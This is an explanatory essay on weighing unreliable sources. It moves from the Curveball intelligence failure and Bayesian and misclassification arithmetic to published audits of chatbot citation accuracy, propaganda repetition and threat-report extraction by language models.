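Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged that the country had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them. Investigators searched after the war and found no evidence of the plants. *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's report on how the agencies went wrong, traces the belief in mobile plants mainly to one man, an Iraqi asylum seeker codenamed Curveball.

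A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's human-intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service would not give the Americans direct access to him. The Pentagon's service saw itself as a "conduit" and did not try to establish whether he was telling the truth, which it considered the analysts' job. The analysts could check whether his story was technically plausible and internally consistent, and they found that it was.

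Even a hundred reports from Curveball did little to show whether the first was true, because if he was inventing his story, he could go on inventing it. The commission made the same point about the president's daily intelligence briefs, in which a "daily drumbeat" of items on one subject looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

Circular reporting does not fully explain this case. Analysts thought three other people had confirmed the mobile plants, with one report each, and the commission did not find that any of them had got the story from Curveball. Their reports were weak for other reasons. One source took back his statement in October 2003. Another, linked to an Iraqi exile group, was already known to be a fabricator. The Pentagon's service had issued a notice about him in May 2002 but failed to recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July.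 Analysts could count four sources, including Curveball, but checking each one would have left very little evidence for the plants.

Later the reasoning did become circular. In May 2003 the CIA pointed to two trailers found in Iraq as evidence of a hidden biological programme. Curveball was shown photographs of them and identified parts that he said resembled those in the plants he had described. His word thus helped to identify the trailers that seemed to confirm his story. The post-war investigators concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

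Over the same years the doubts dropped out of the written assessments. In December 2000 an intelligence report said that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" Iraq had made biological agents, but added that this was unconfirmed. In October 2001 a CIA centre judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three of them. By September 2002 the director of central intelligence was telling senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production. A Senate committee later called this practice "layering". According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, the committee found that the agencies had built new assessments on old ones without carrying their uncertainties forward. In the Port Ansel example, a second analyst would be doing the same by taking "weapons at an earlier rally" from the file as a fact, with a ratio of 8, when the chatbot's answer supported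 a ratio of only 2.2.

The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported, from the commission's findings, that Curveball's influence also spread to subjects on which he claimed no inside knowledge. A false item about one part of a programme can change how analysts read the rest of the evidence about it.

Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile plants took. Analysts set the images aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. That was possible, but by Bayes' rule, if a clear route would have made Curveball more believable, the wall had to make him less believable. The possibility of deception could weaken this effect but not remove it. An analyst who counts a clear route as support and a wall as neutral can only become more confident in Curveball.

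### How people handle a doubtful fact

Psychologists were studying this problem thirty years before the invasion, some of them for the US Army. They suspected that people simplify the inference, perhaps by treating an unreliable report "as if" it were perfectly reliable and so skipping the first step. In *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference*, Gettys, Kelly and Peterson (1973) considered a subtler possibility, that people settle on the most likely version of events and mostly ignore the others at the next step.

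Johnson tested 22 soldiers who had just trained to interpret images. Each problem showed two urns with opposite mixtures of red and blue balls. An agent reported which colours someone had drawn from one of the urns, and the soldier had to pick the likelier urn and give odds. The agents sometimes lied, but each told the truth at a known rate, such as 60% or 90% of the time.

The soldiers nearly always picked the right urn. They also lowered their odds for less reliable agents, but in the wrong way. Twenty of the 21 whose answers Johnson analysed described working out the odds as though the report were true and then multiplying by the agent's reliability. On average, their answers had a correlation of 0.80 with a rule of this kind and 0.31 with Bayes' rule.

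The rule of multiplying the odds by the agent's reliability goes badly wrong when the evidence looks strongest. Suppose one urn holds 95 red balls and 5 blue, another holds 5 red and 95 blue, and an agent who is 60% reliable reports that a single ball drawn from one of them was red. If the report were certain, the odds would be 19 to 1 in favor of the mostly red urn. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 11.4 to 1. The correct answer is 0.59 / 0.41, or about 1.4 to 1, because an agent who lies 40% of the time could easily have seen a blue ball. Johnson noted that the soldiers were ignoring the possibility that something other than the reported event had happened.

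In practice the soldiers' errors were smaller than this, because people in such experiments tend to be too cautious with reliable evidence, which partly offset the mistake. Their odds were generally too low when the agent was trustworthy and too high with the least trustworthy agent.

*Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974) describes an experiment in which 18 enlisted men had to identify the type of an enemy division. Sometimes they had information about the division itself, sometimes about a battalion in it, and sometimes only about a company, which left two uncertain steps between the evidence and the answer. The more steps there were, the more their estimates exceeded what the evidence justified.

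Johnson and Halpin's remedy was to have people judge each link and a computer combine the judgments. They tested this in an exercise where intelligence officers read 50 messages about an opposing force and estimated whether it would attack, defend or withdraw. Officers who used the staged model gave higher probabilities to what the force actually did, and recognised it earlier. But the experimenters had supplied the probabilities that linked the stages, which may have made the model look better than it was. Most of the officers liked the system but did not expect it to make them more accurate.

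These were small experiments on soldiers, and judging urns is very different from assessing a threat. The experiments probably made the task easier than it is in an office, because Johnson told his subjects exactly how often each agent lied. An analyst reading a chatbot's answer has to recognize for himself that some of it may be wrong.

### Counting incidents

The same arithmetic applies to counting records as to judging a single case. Suppose a police force has 2,000 incident reports, of which 100, or 5%, describe real attacks. A classifier, which could be a clerk or a language model, labels each report as an attack or not. It labels 90% of the real attacks correctly, which is its sensitivity (h), and 95% of the other reports correctly, which is its specificity (1 − f).

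The classifier finds 90 of the 100 attacks but also labels 95 of the 1,900 other incidents as attacks. The force therefore records 185 attacks, just over half of them false. Although both error rates seem low, the published attack rate is 9.25%, nearly double the true rate of 5%.

As before, most of the error comes from false reports. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would still leave 95 false attacks, or 49% of those recorded. Raising the specificity from 95% to 99% would cut the false attacks to 19, or about 17% of those recorded.

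Errors also distort trends. If real attacks doubled to 10% of incidents, the recorded rate would rise only from 9.25% to 13.5%. If instead a software update lowered the specificity to 90% and nothing else changed, the recorded rate would rise to 14%. An official looking at the annual figures could easily mistake the effect of the update for a rise in attacks.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and a standard correction for it. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how it works. The recorded rate is the share of cases that are real and detected plus the share that are unreal and wrongly flagged:

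recorded rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the police force, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%, the correct figure.

The formula works only if sensitivity and specificity do not add up to exactly 1. If they do, the classifier flags real attacks and other incidents equally often, so its output carries no information. Both figures must also be accurate for the records being analysed. A British force may not learn much about how software handles protests from a vendor's test of it on American burglary reports. If the classifier makes more mistakes about one kind of group or in one year, the force needs separate error rates for each group or year.

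The correction formula sometimes gives an impossible result. If the force had recorded attacks in only 3% of incidents, the corrected rate would be about minus 2%. A classifier with a specificity of 95% should flag about 5% of incidents even if there are no attacks, so a result that far below zero suggests that the specificity estimate is wrong. Small samples can also produce negative results by chance.

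The corrected figure can be very uncertain. In an HIV survey in East Africa described by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance came from the estimate of the test's specificity, which was based on a validation study with only 32 uninfected people. A force that checks its classifier on a few dozen harmless incidents would get a similarly uncertain corrected figure.

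The formula also cannot correct individual records. The force can use it to estimate that about 95 of its 185 recorded attacks are false, but not to identify which ones, so an officer who opens a single file still has a roughly even chance of reading about an attack that did not happen.

### Unknown and shared errors

Unlike the analyst in the Port Ansel example, a real analyst almost never knows the rates h and f. These rates differ between questions, subjects and versions of a chatbot, and a published accuracy score seldom measures either of them directly.

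He can still work backwards and ask how unreliable the source would have to be to change his mind. Suppose he would recommend extra officers if a fight were more likely than not. With h at 0.95, the report raises the probability of a fight above 50% only if f is below about 0.11. He may not know f, but he can often say whether he trusts the source that much. If he can't, the report should not determine his recommendation.

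Errors that sources share are harder to deal with. An analyst who asks three different chatbots the same question may overcount the evidence, because all three may find the same false blog or have learned the same rumour in training. If their errors were independent, all three would report imaginary weapons 2.7% of the time. If shared sources raise that figure to 15% and everything else stays the same, their agreement justifies 45% confidence, not 61%. The three answers would look the same whether or not the errors were independent, so the analyst has to trace where each chatbot got its information.

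The formula also assumes that the source's mistakes don't depend on whether the hypothesis is true, which is doubtful for a notorious group. People tell false stories about groups they already fear, and a violent group may attract more of them than a peaceful one. In that case, even a false story is weak evidence of violence. But a rival may also smear a group because it is peaceful and popular, and then the story should lower the analyst's suspicion of the group.

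## Audits of citations and whether sources say what answers claim

Many published error rates for chatbots come from citation audits, in which people or other models open the pages an answer cites and compare them with the answer. These audits measure whether the cited pages support the answer, not whether the answer is true, so an analyst cannot use their results directly as the false-report rate, f, in Bayes' rule. The analyst can use them to judge how risky it is to copy a cited sentence without opening the link.

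### Journalists test the products

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, is the best-known early audit. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight search tools, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, copied an excerpt from each article, and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article within the first three results. The researchers then checked by hand whether each tool had found the right article, publisher and address.

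The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered. Paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

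The 60% comes from a test of tracing passages to their origin, so it doesn't measure how often chatbot answers are false. Some publishers had also blocked the tools from reading their sites, and the researchers ran each query only once. Still, the task is close to an analyst's search for a root source, the first document or witness behind later reports. The tools sometimes linked to a copy on Yahoo News instead of the original, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 links led to error pages.

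*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used more ordinary questions. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorial comment and the separation of fact from opinion, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20%.

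Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, so the average without Gemini would have been about 18%. The journalists had begun each question with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". Gemini often credited the requested broadcaster without linking to its pages. For example, it attributed an account of the Los Angeles fires to the Canadian broadcaster CBC but linked to five pages from other organisations. The EBU and BBC think the request may have caused this behaviour. If so, users who don't name a preferred source would see less of it.

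Some of the individual errors would matter a great deal in a police record. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man was exonerated, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was under way. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" based on an article from 2006. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. An analyst could make the same mistake by taking a clean record as evidence that nothing happened.

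The journalists knew their own coverage well, but they were not neutral, because they were judging products that compete with their employers for readers, and CBC was suing OpenAI at the time. Even so, in the BBC's evaluations, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and Copilot's rate of sourcing problems fell from 27% to 10%. The comparison is rough because the BBC had moved from paid to free versions of some products.

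Both audits are now dated. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o during the EBU study, and its developer has replaced that model several times since. The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered the EBU's call for new AI rules in July 2026, still quoted the 45% and 31% figures from the year before.

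The fact-checking charity Full Fact began a smaller audit in 2026, reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures or presented rules for one part of the UK as though they applied everywhere, and they attributed claims to sources inconsistently. Repeating the questions also showed that a chatbot's answer can change from day to day, which the Tow Center's single run could not detect.

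### Google's summaries

Automated audits can check far more claims than people can. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study of the summaries that Google places above its search results, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and used software to compare each claim with the pages cited for it. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. A cited page conflicted with 4.1% of them, and the software could not find another 7.0% in the text it was able to retrieve.

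Some of that 7.0% may have been in a part of the page that the software could not read. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical summaries, handles this problem by classing a statement as indeterminate if the readable pages do not support it and at least one cited page is missing. The researchers also counted uncited statements separately. They could score only 12,175 of the 24,060 statements they identified. An analyst who reads that a certain percentage of statements had support should therefore ask how many the researchers left out. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which did not appear on any of the cited pages.

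### Working links and unsupported claims

Research agents have done worse. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a PricewaterhouseCoopers study, tested 14 models in May 2026. Each model ran inside the researchers' own agent, so the results don't apply directly to ChatGPT or Copilot as people use them. Software matched every sentence in a report with its citations and downloaded the cited pages. It then checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same subject as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A language model judged the last two.

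For the frontier models (the most capable from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right subject. The pages supported the answers' claims much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 49%. A reader who only checks that a link opens and glances at the headline would miss almost all of these failures.

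Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, the model's requests to run a search or open a page. The table shows the share of citations that supported their claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

They attribute the fall to information overload. They say that the more passages a model has to combine, the more often it confuses which fact came from which page. This result would trouble analysts, who generally assume a longer search produces a better-sourced report. But several features of the scoring could have lowered the figures.

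The judge may not have been given the whole of each page when it tested support. For the test of subject matter, the researchers cut pages to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, but they don't mention a limit for the test of support. If they made the same cut there, the judge would have marked a claim as unsupported whenever the evidence came later in the page, because a fact that was "absent" scored zero. The cut would hardly affect the relevance scores, since a page's subject is usually clear from its opening. The gap between relevance and support would then look wider than it was.

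A cut of this kind could not explain everything. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored 77%, so the cut can have lowered its score by at most 23 points. It would also have applied equally to reports based on two tool calls and on 150. It could account for GPT-5.4's fall to 17% only if reports based on longer searches drew far more of their facts from deep inside long documents. That is possible, since a long search may turn up more official reports and fewer short articles, but nobody has tested it.

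How sentences were matched to pages may matter more. The judge compared each sentence with one cited page at a time. Suppose a sentence about the invented Port Ansel rally says that a fight broke out nearby and that a court cleared the League's members, citing a newspaper for the fight and the ruling for the rest. The two pages together support the sentence, but each lacks half of it, so both citations would probably fail. An agent that has read more pages is likely to write more sentences that combine sources. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation was not intended to cover.

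The samples were small too, at least for the shortest searches. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two tool calls matches 11 supported citations out of 14, and with so few the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. Claude's 57.9% at 150 calls matches 11 out of 19, or 22 out of 38, so its decline could partly be chance. GPT-5.4's fall between 10 and 150 calls is harder to attribute to chance, because those percentages imply roughly a hundred citations or more at each end. The paper describes 130 research questions, but the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, fits 30 questions per model and cannot come from 130.

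The scoring was lenient in one respect, since a claim passed if the page was merely "consistent" with it. On balance, the support percentages are probably too low, and the effect of longer searches is plausible but unproven. The finding that working links and relevant pages are weak evidence that a source supports a claim is much safer, because it holds for every frontier model and every search length.

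Another explanation for the decline is that an agent that retrieves many pages may pass less of each one to the model that writes the answer. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested how much this matters, using a model small enough to run on a laptop. The share of the model's cited claims that had support rose from 45% to 58% when it saw 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400. The share rose from 37% to 58% when Chaganti supplied the correct papers instead of search results.

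OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Onweller and colleagues' test, and nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of the models that came out in late 2026. The percentages are therefore out of date, but newer models do not always cite better than older ones. In the test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, down from 77% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, down from 59% for GPT-5.2.

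### Finding the agent that made the mistake

Knowing that a final report contains unsupported claims does not help a system's developers much if several models helped produce it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) examined three open-source research agents that led a public ranking in May: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The study compares this to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next.

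The researchers judged each agent only against what it had received. For a given sentence, a judge model looks for passages in the agent's input that support it. If they do not fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination. If they do, the judge discards any passages that had no citation and tests whether the rest still fully support the sentence. Finally, it checks whether the agent passed on the citations that the sentence needs. These checks give four types of error, shown here with examples from the study.

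| Error | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something its input did not fully support | Claims about food spending in Japan went beyond the agent's notes |
| Uncited input reliance | Relied on a note that had no citation | A passage on investment software repeated another agent's uncited summary |
| Uncited output | Left out a citation that it had received | A sentence on Berkshire Hathaway's plans lost its link to the 1992 shareholder letter |
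| Insufficient citations | Cited some of the pages it needed but not all | Figures from one World Bank document appeared with a link to another |

The method traces an error in the final report back to where it began. It first tests the agent that wrote the sentence and stops if that agent made a mistake. Otherwise, it tests the agent that produced the supporting passage, and continues back until it finds a mistake or reaches the original web page.

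Mistakes appeared in 3.8% of the extracts that AI-Q's searcher copied word for word from pages, compared with 62.0% of the sentences in its summaries. The comparison is not quite fair, because an extract could fail only by losing necessary context, while a summary could fail in any of the four ways, including by missing a citation. AI-Q's summaries also merge up to three pages. Two other systems summarise one page at a time and had lower error rates. MS-Agent's searcher made mistakes in only 0.9% of sentences, and TrajectoryKit, which uses a weaker model, made them in 14.9%. Merging pages seems to be the main danger, though the three systems use different models and the study did not vary one factor at a time.

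AI-Q's researcher also made mistakes in 70.8% of sentences, and its orchestrator in 30.9%. Yet the method traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, partly because the orchestrator writes the final text and does not use everything the researcher sends it. The backward search is also biased towards blaming the last agent. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the search stops at the orchestrator and misses the invention.

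About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and most of the others involved citations. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to real sources. Such errors are especially harmful for analysts, who may trust a claim more because it includes an exact number.

The researchers measured citation recall, the share of claims needing a source that the cited pages fully support. On 20 research questions, it was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. They then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher agent's notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. Each change raised recall from about 64.5% to just under 70%, which still left about three in ten of these claims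 without full support. Neither made the reports worse on a standard measure of quality. Each average has a margin of error of roughly six to eight points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The judge chose the same label as human annotators for only 76% of 50 sentences. Under its instructions, a statement counted as fully supported if the documents supported "most information" in it. "Police found a knife" could therefore be marked as fully supported by a page that reads "police reportedly found a knife", although "reportedly" may be the most important word to an analyst. The study shows that facts and citations get lost between agents, but it probably undercounts lost caveats.

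### Support and influence

A cited page can support a claim without having influenced the answer. In one hallucination that Hirsch and colleagues found, the orchestrator wrote more about Japanese food spending than its notes contained. The page it cited did discuss some of the extra points, but the model had apparently learned them in training.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a formula for influence. For a claim c and a document d,

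influence = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)

If an answer about Port Ansel cites a newspaper for the claim that a fight took place, one could test the newspaper's influence by deleting it from the retrieved pages and asking the question again many times. If the model reports the fight just as often, the newspaper scores zero for influence on that claim. This measure can miss a source's influence when two pages contain the same fact. Removing either page alone changes nothing, so both score zero even if the model relied on them.

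In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how models choose which passage to cite. They gave a small model five passages and a question, then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited. When they asked again, the model often cited the altered passage for the same claim, even though the passage it had first cited was still there. In one case, it had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary.

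Citations moved in this way for 14% of claims on a set of Wikipedia-based questions and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three models with extra training in searching did no better, presumably because that training rewarded only correct answers. The result shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a page. It is weaker evidence of where the original answer came from, because the added words made the cartoon page seem to support the claim a little.

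*The Deterministic Horizon* repeats a higher estimate of up to 57% for citations that models attach after composing an answer. Raw citation rates can mislead. In one version of Khan and Bhuyan's test, the model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, but it had already cited that passage in every case before they altered it.

When an analyst is trying to establish a single fact, whether a cited source supports the claim matters more than whether the chatbot used that source to produce its answer. A newspaper report of a fight is evidence of the fight even if the chatbot never used it. Whether the chatbot used the source matters when the analyst counts sources, because several chatbots may have learned the same rumour in training and each cited a different page for it, and the analyst could then count one rumour as several independent reports.

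### Faithful citations of false pages

None of these tests checks whether the cited page is true, so an answer that accurately reports a false page, such as the rival group's blog about Port Ansel, would pass them.

In 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president. Copilot gave a false figure and cited an article headlined "Taiwan Region Leader Lai Faces Impeachment Push After 8M Sign Petition" on AmigoNews, one of 13 sites in a fake-news network reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. Onweller's scoring would have given this citation full marks, because the link worked and the page was on the right subject and contained the claim.

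For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. In July 2026 they put two questions about each story to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Grok and Meta AI. On average, the chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked about the petition in one of these stories, ChatGPT questioned the source, as an analyst should, and warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data.

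The first page of ordinary search results also failed to challenge the false stories more often than the chatbots did. Summaries on search pages were less reliable, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed than when it succeeded. This suggests that bad pages contributed to its failures, though there may have been fewer good pages to find for the harder questions.

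This looks better than the results from early 2025, when NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from Pravda, a Moscow-based network of sites. *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (The Daily Declaration, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time and that seven of the ten cited the network's own articles. The two tests used different stories and scoring, so they do not establish a trend. The headline of Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) indicates that the problem persists.

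A chatbot can also fail to debunk a false story without repeating it. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Getting no answer wastes some of an analyst's time but doesn't put a false statement in his file.

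Blocking known propaganda sites would remove only some of the false pages. In the NPR test, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine, so an analyst who graded the source by its name would have graded the wrong source. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

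Reputable outlets also make mistakes. In June 2025, The Telegraph and an Australian news site carried a claim that China had sent a mysterious transport plane to Iran. The airline, Cargolux, replied that its tracking data showed no flight entering Iranian airspace. NewsGuard, which had given the Australian site a perfect score for reliability, found chatbots repeating the claim as fact. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of a source in Google's summaries had little to do with whether it supported the claim it was cited for, so a high rate of citation support doesn't show that a system has chosen good sources.

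The danger is greatest on subjects that little has been written about, such as a small protest group in one town. A Lawfare article argues that a handful of unreliable pages can shape the whole answer on an obscure subject. NPR cites a working paper that found more errors where there were many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

Language models can check claims more accurately when they are given better sources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models claims to judge, along with summaries of professional fact-checks. The best score was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. But the summaries came from journalists who had already investigated such claims, and an analyst asking about next week's rally in Port Ansel is unlikely to find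 similar work to draw on.

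## Tests on threat reports and incident records

Citation audits check whether a page supports a sentence. Threat analysts in computer security read about an attack and copy the details into fixed fields, which other people and their software then use without seeing the original page.

### What analysts extract

A threat report describes an attack in prose, often over several thousand words. An analyst reads it to pick out the actor (the group responsible), the campaign (a series of attacks by that group), the dates, the vulnerabilities the attackers exploited and the techniques they used. Publicly known vulnerabilities have standard numbers called CVE codes. Techniques have numbers in ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, where phishing is T1566. The analyst also collects indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attacker such as internet addresses and the digital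 fingerprints of malicious files.

Security teams load shared indicators into blocklists. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harmless address on such a list causes false alarms in every organisation that blocks it, whereas a missing address means one lost chance to detect an attack. Missing a technique can do more damage, because organisations choose their defences by technique. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) warns that they may then overlook the matching defence. A wrong actor or date is likely to end up in statistics on who attacks whom.

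Some of these errors are hard to spot. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that listed a commit ID, the label of a saved version of code, as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Both are strings of 40 letters and digits. Another answer paired a real ATT&CK number with the name of a different technique, so checking that the number existed would not have exposed the mistake.

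### Three models and 350 reports

CTIBench, a 2024 set of tests, was an early attempt to measure how well language models do this work. It relied partly on multiple-choice questions, and Chen and colleagues object that analysts almost never identify an attacker by choosing from four options. Quizzes can make models look very capable. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites a quiz on which GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%.

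In a more realistic test in 2025, researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 real reports from a collection of 350, which averaged about 3,000 words and covered 86 groups. They measured precision, the share of the items a model listed that were correct, and recall, the share of all correct items that the model listed. The table gives the range across the three models when they had instructions but no worked examples.

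| Field | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Vulnerabilities | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Attack method | 53–68% | 74–83% |

The researchers emphasised what the models missed, including at least one in ten vulnerabilities. False entries were more common, making up about three in ten of the vulnerabilities the models listed. The answer key included only vulnerabilities that the group had exploited, so some of the false entries may have been real vulnerability codes that a report mentioned in passing.

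The researchers then tried two standard remedies. Few-shot prompting adds worked examples to the instructions, and fine-tuning gives the model extra training on such examples. They compared the results using F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Few-shot examples raised F1 for vulnerabilities by three to six points but lowered it for actors by three to seven. Fine-tuning cut the campaign scores from above 70% to about 60%, though it raised Gemini's F1 for attack methods from 71% to 87%. The fine-tuning results may contain a copying error, because GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 have identical scores in all four fields, which is very unlikely for two different models.

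To measure consistency, the researchers ran the same inputs ten times on settings meant to make the answers repeatable. They concluded that the models were inconsistent, but the intervals around the average scores for extracting facts from reports were at most about three points wide. Individual answers can change while the average stays stable, so an analyst who submitted one report twice might still get a different threat actor each time. The published intervals do not measure how often this happened.

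The researchers could measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, only for GPT-4o, because word probabilities were unavailable for the other two models. They calculated the confidence level for each field by multiplying the probabilities of the words in the answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13 points for attack methods and 28 for vulnerabilities. With a gap of 28 points, a model that is 90% confident might be right only 62% of the time. Few-shot examples widened the gap for vulnerabilities to 35 points, even though they made the answers more accurate. The researchers called the models overconfident, but this measure does not show whether confidence was above or below accuracy, and multiplying probabilities gives any long answer a low confidence level.

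The models did much worse without a report. Given only a group's name and description, they recalled 6% to 17% of the vulnerabilities it had exploited and named the right country 70% to 78% of the time. An analyst whose chatbot does not search the web relies on this kind of recall.

### From triage to a finished report

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, based their test on the daily work of a threat-intelligence team. Analysts choose which articles deserve attention (triage), look for further sources (deep search), and then draft a report. The test used GPT-4o, o3-mini, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all of which are now old.

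In triage, the models kept at least 91% of the articles that the experts had accepted, but most of what they kept was irrelevant. GPT-4o's precision was only 36% when it worked from short descriptions. Such filtering may still be useful. The published percentages are consistent with 99 relevant articles among the 488, with GPT-4o keeping 273 articles, including 98 of the relevant ones. An analyst could then have skipped 215 articles and missed one relevant article.

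In deep search, GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 pages per incident that added new information, while the fine-tuned models found fewer than one. The judge was a language model that checked only whether the information was new, so a page containing an invented detail could count as a success.

Drafting produced the widest range of results. Precision was between 69% and 88% for indicators and between 18% and 35% for ATT&CK techniques, and the models found less than a quarter of the techniques that the experts had identified. *CTIFoundry* (2026) describes two common mistakes in this task. Software may mistake defensive advice, such as "enforce MFA" (require a second proof of identity at login), for something the attackers did. It may also miss a technique that the report describes only by its result, such as "encrypts files".

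Chen and colleagues also tested their own assistant, which checks technical details against outside databases and shows its drafts to experts. They write that it improved the precision of indicators by 26 percentage points, but their results table shows gains of 2 to 5 points. GPT-4o's gain was 2.6 points, so the 26 may come from a misplaced decimal point.

### Agents that investigate alerts

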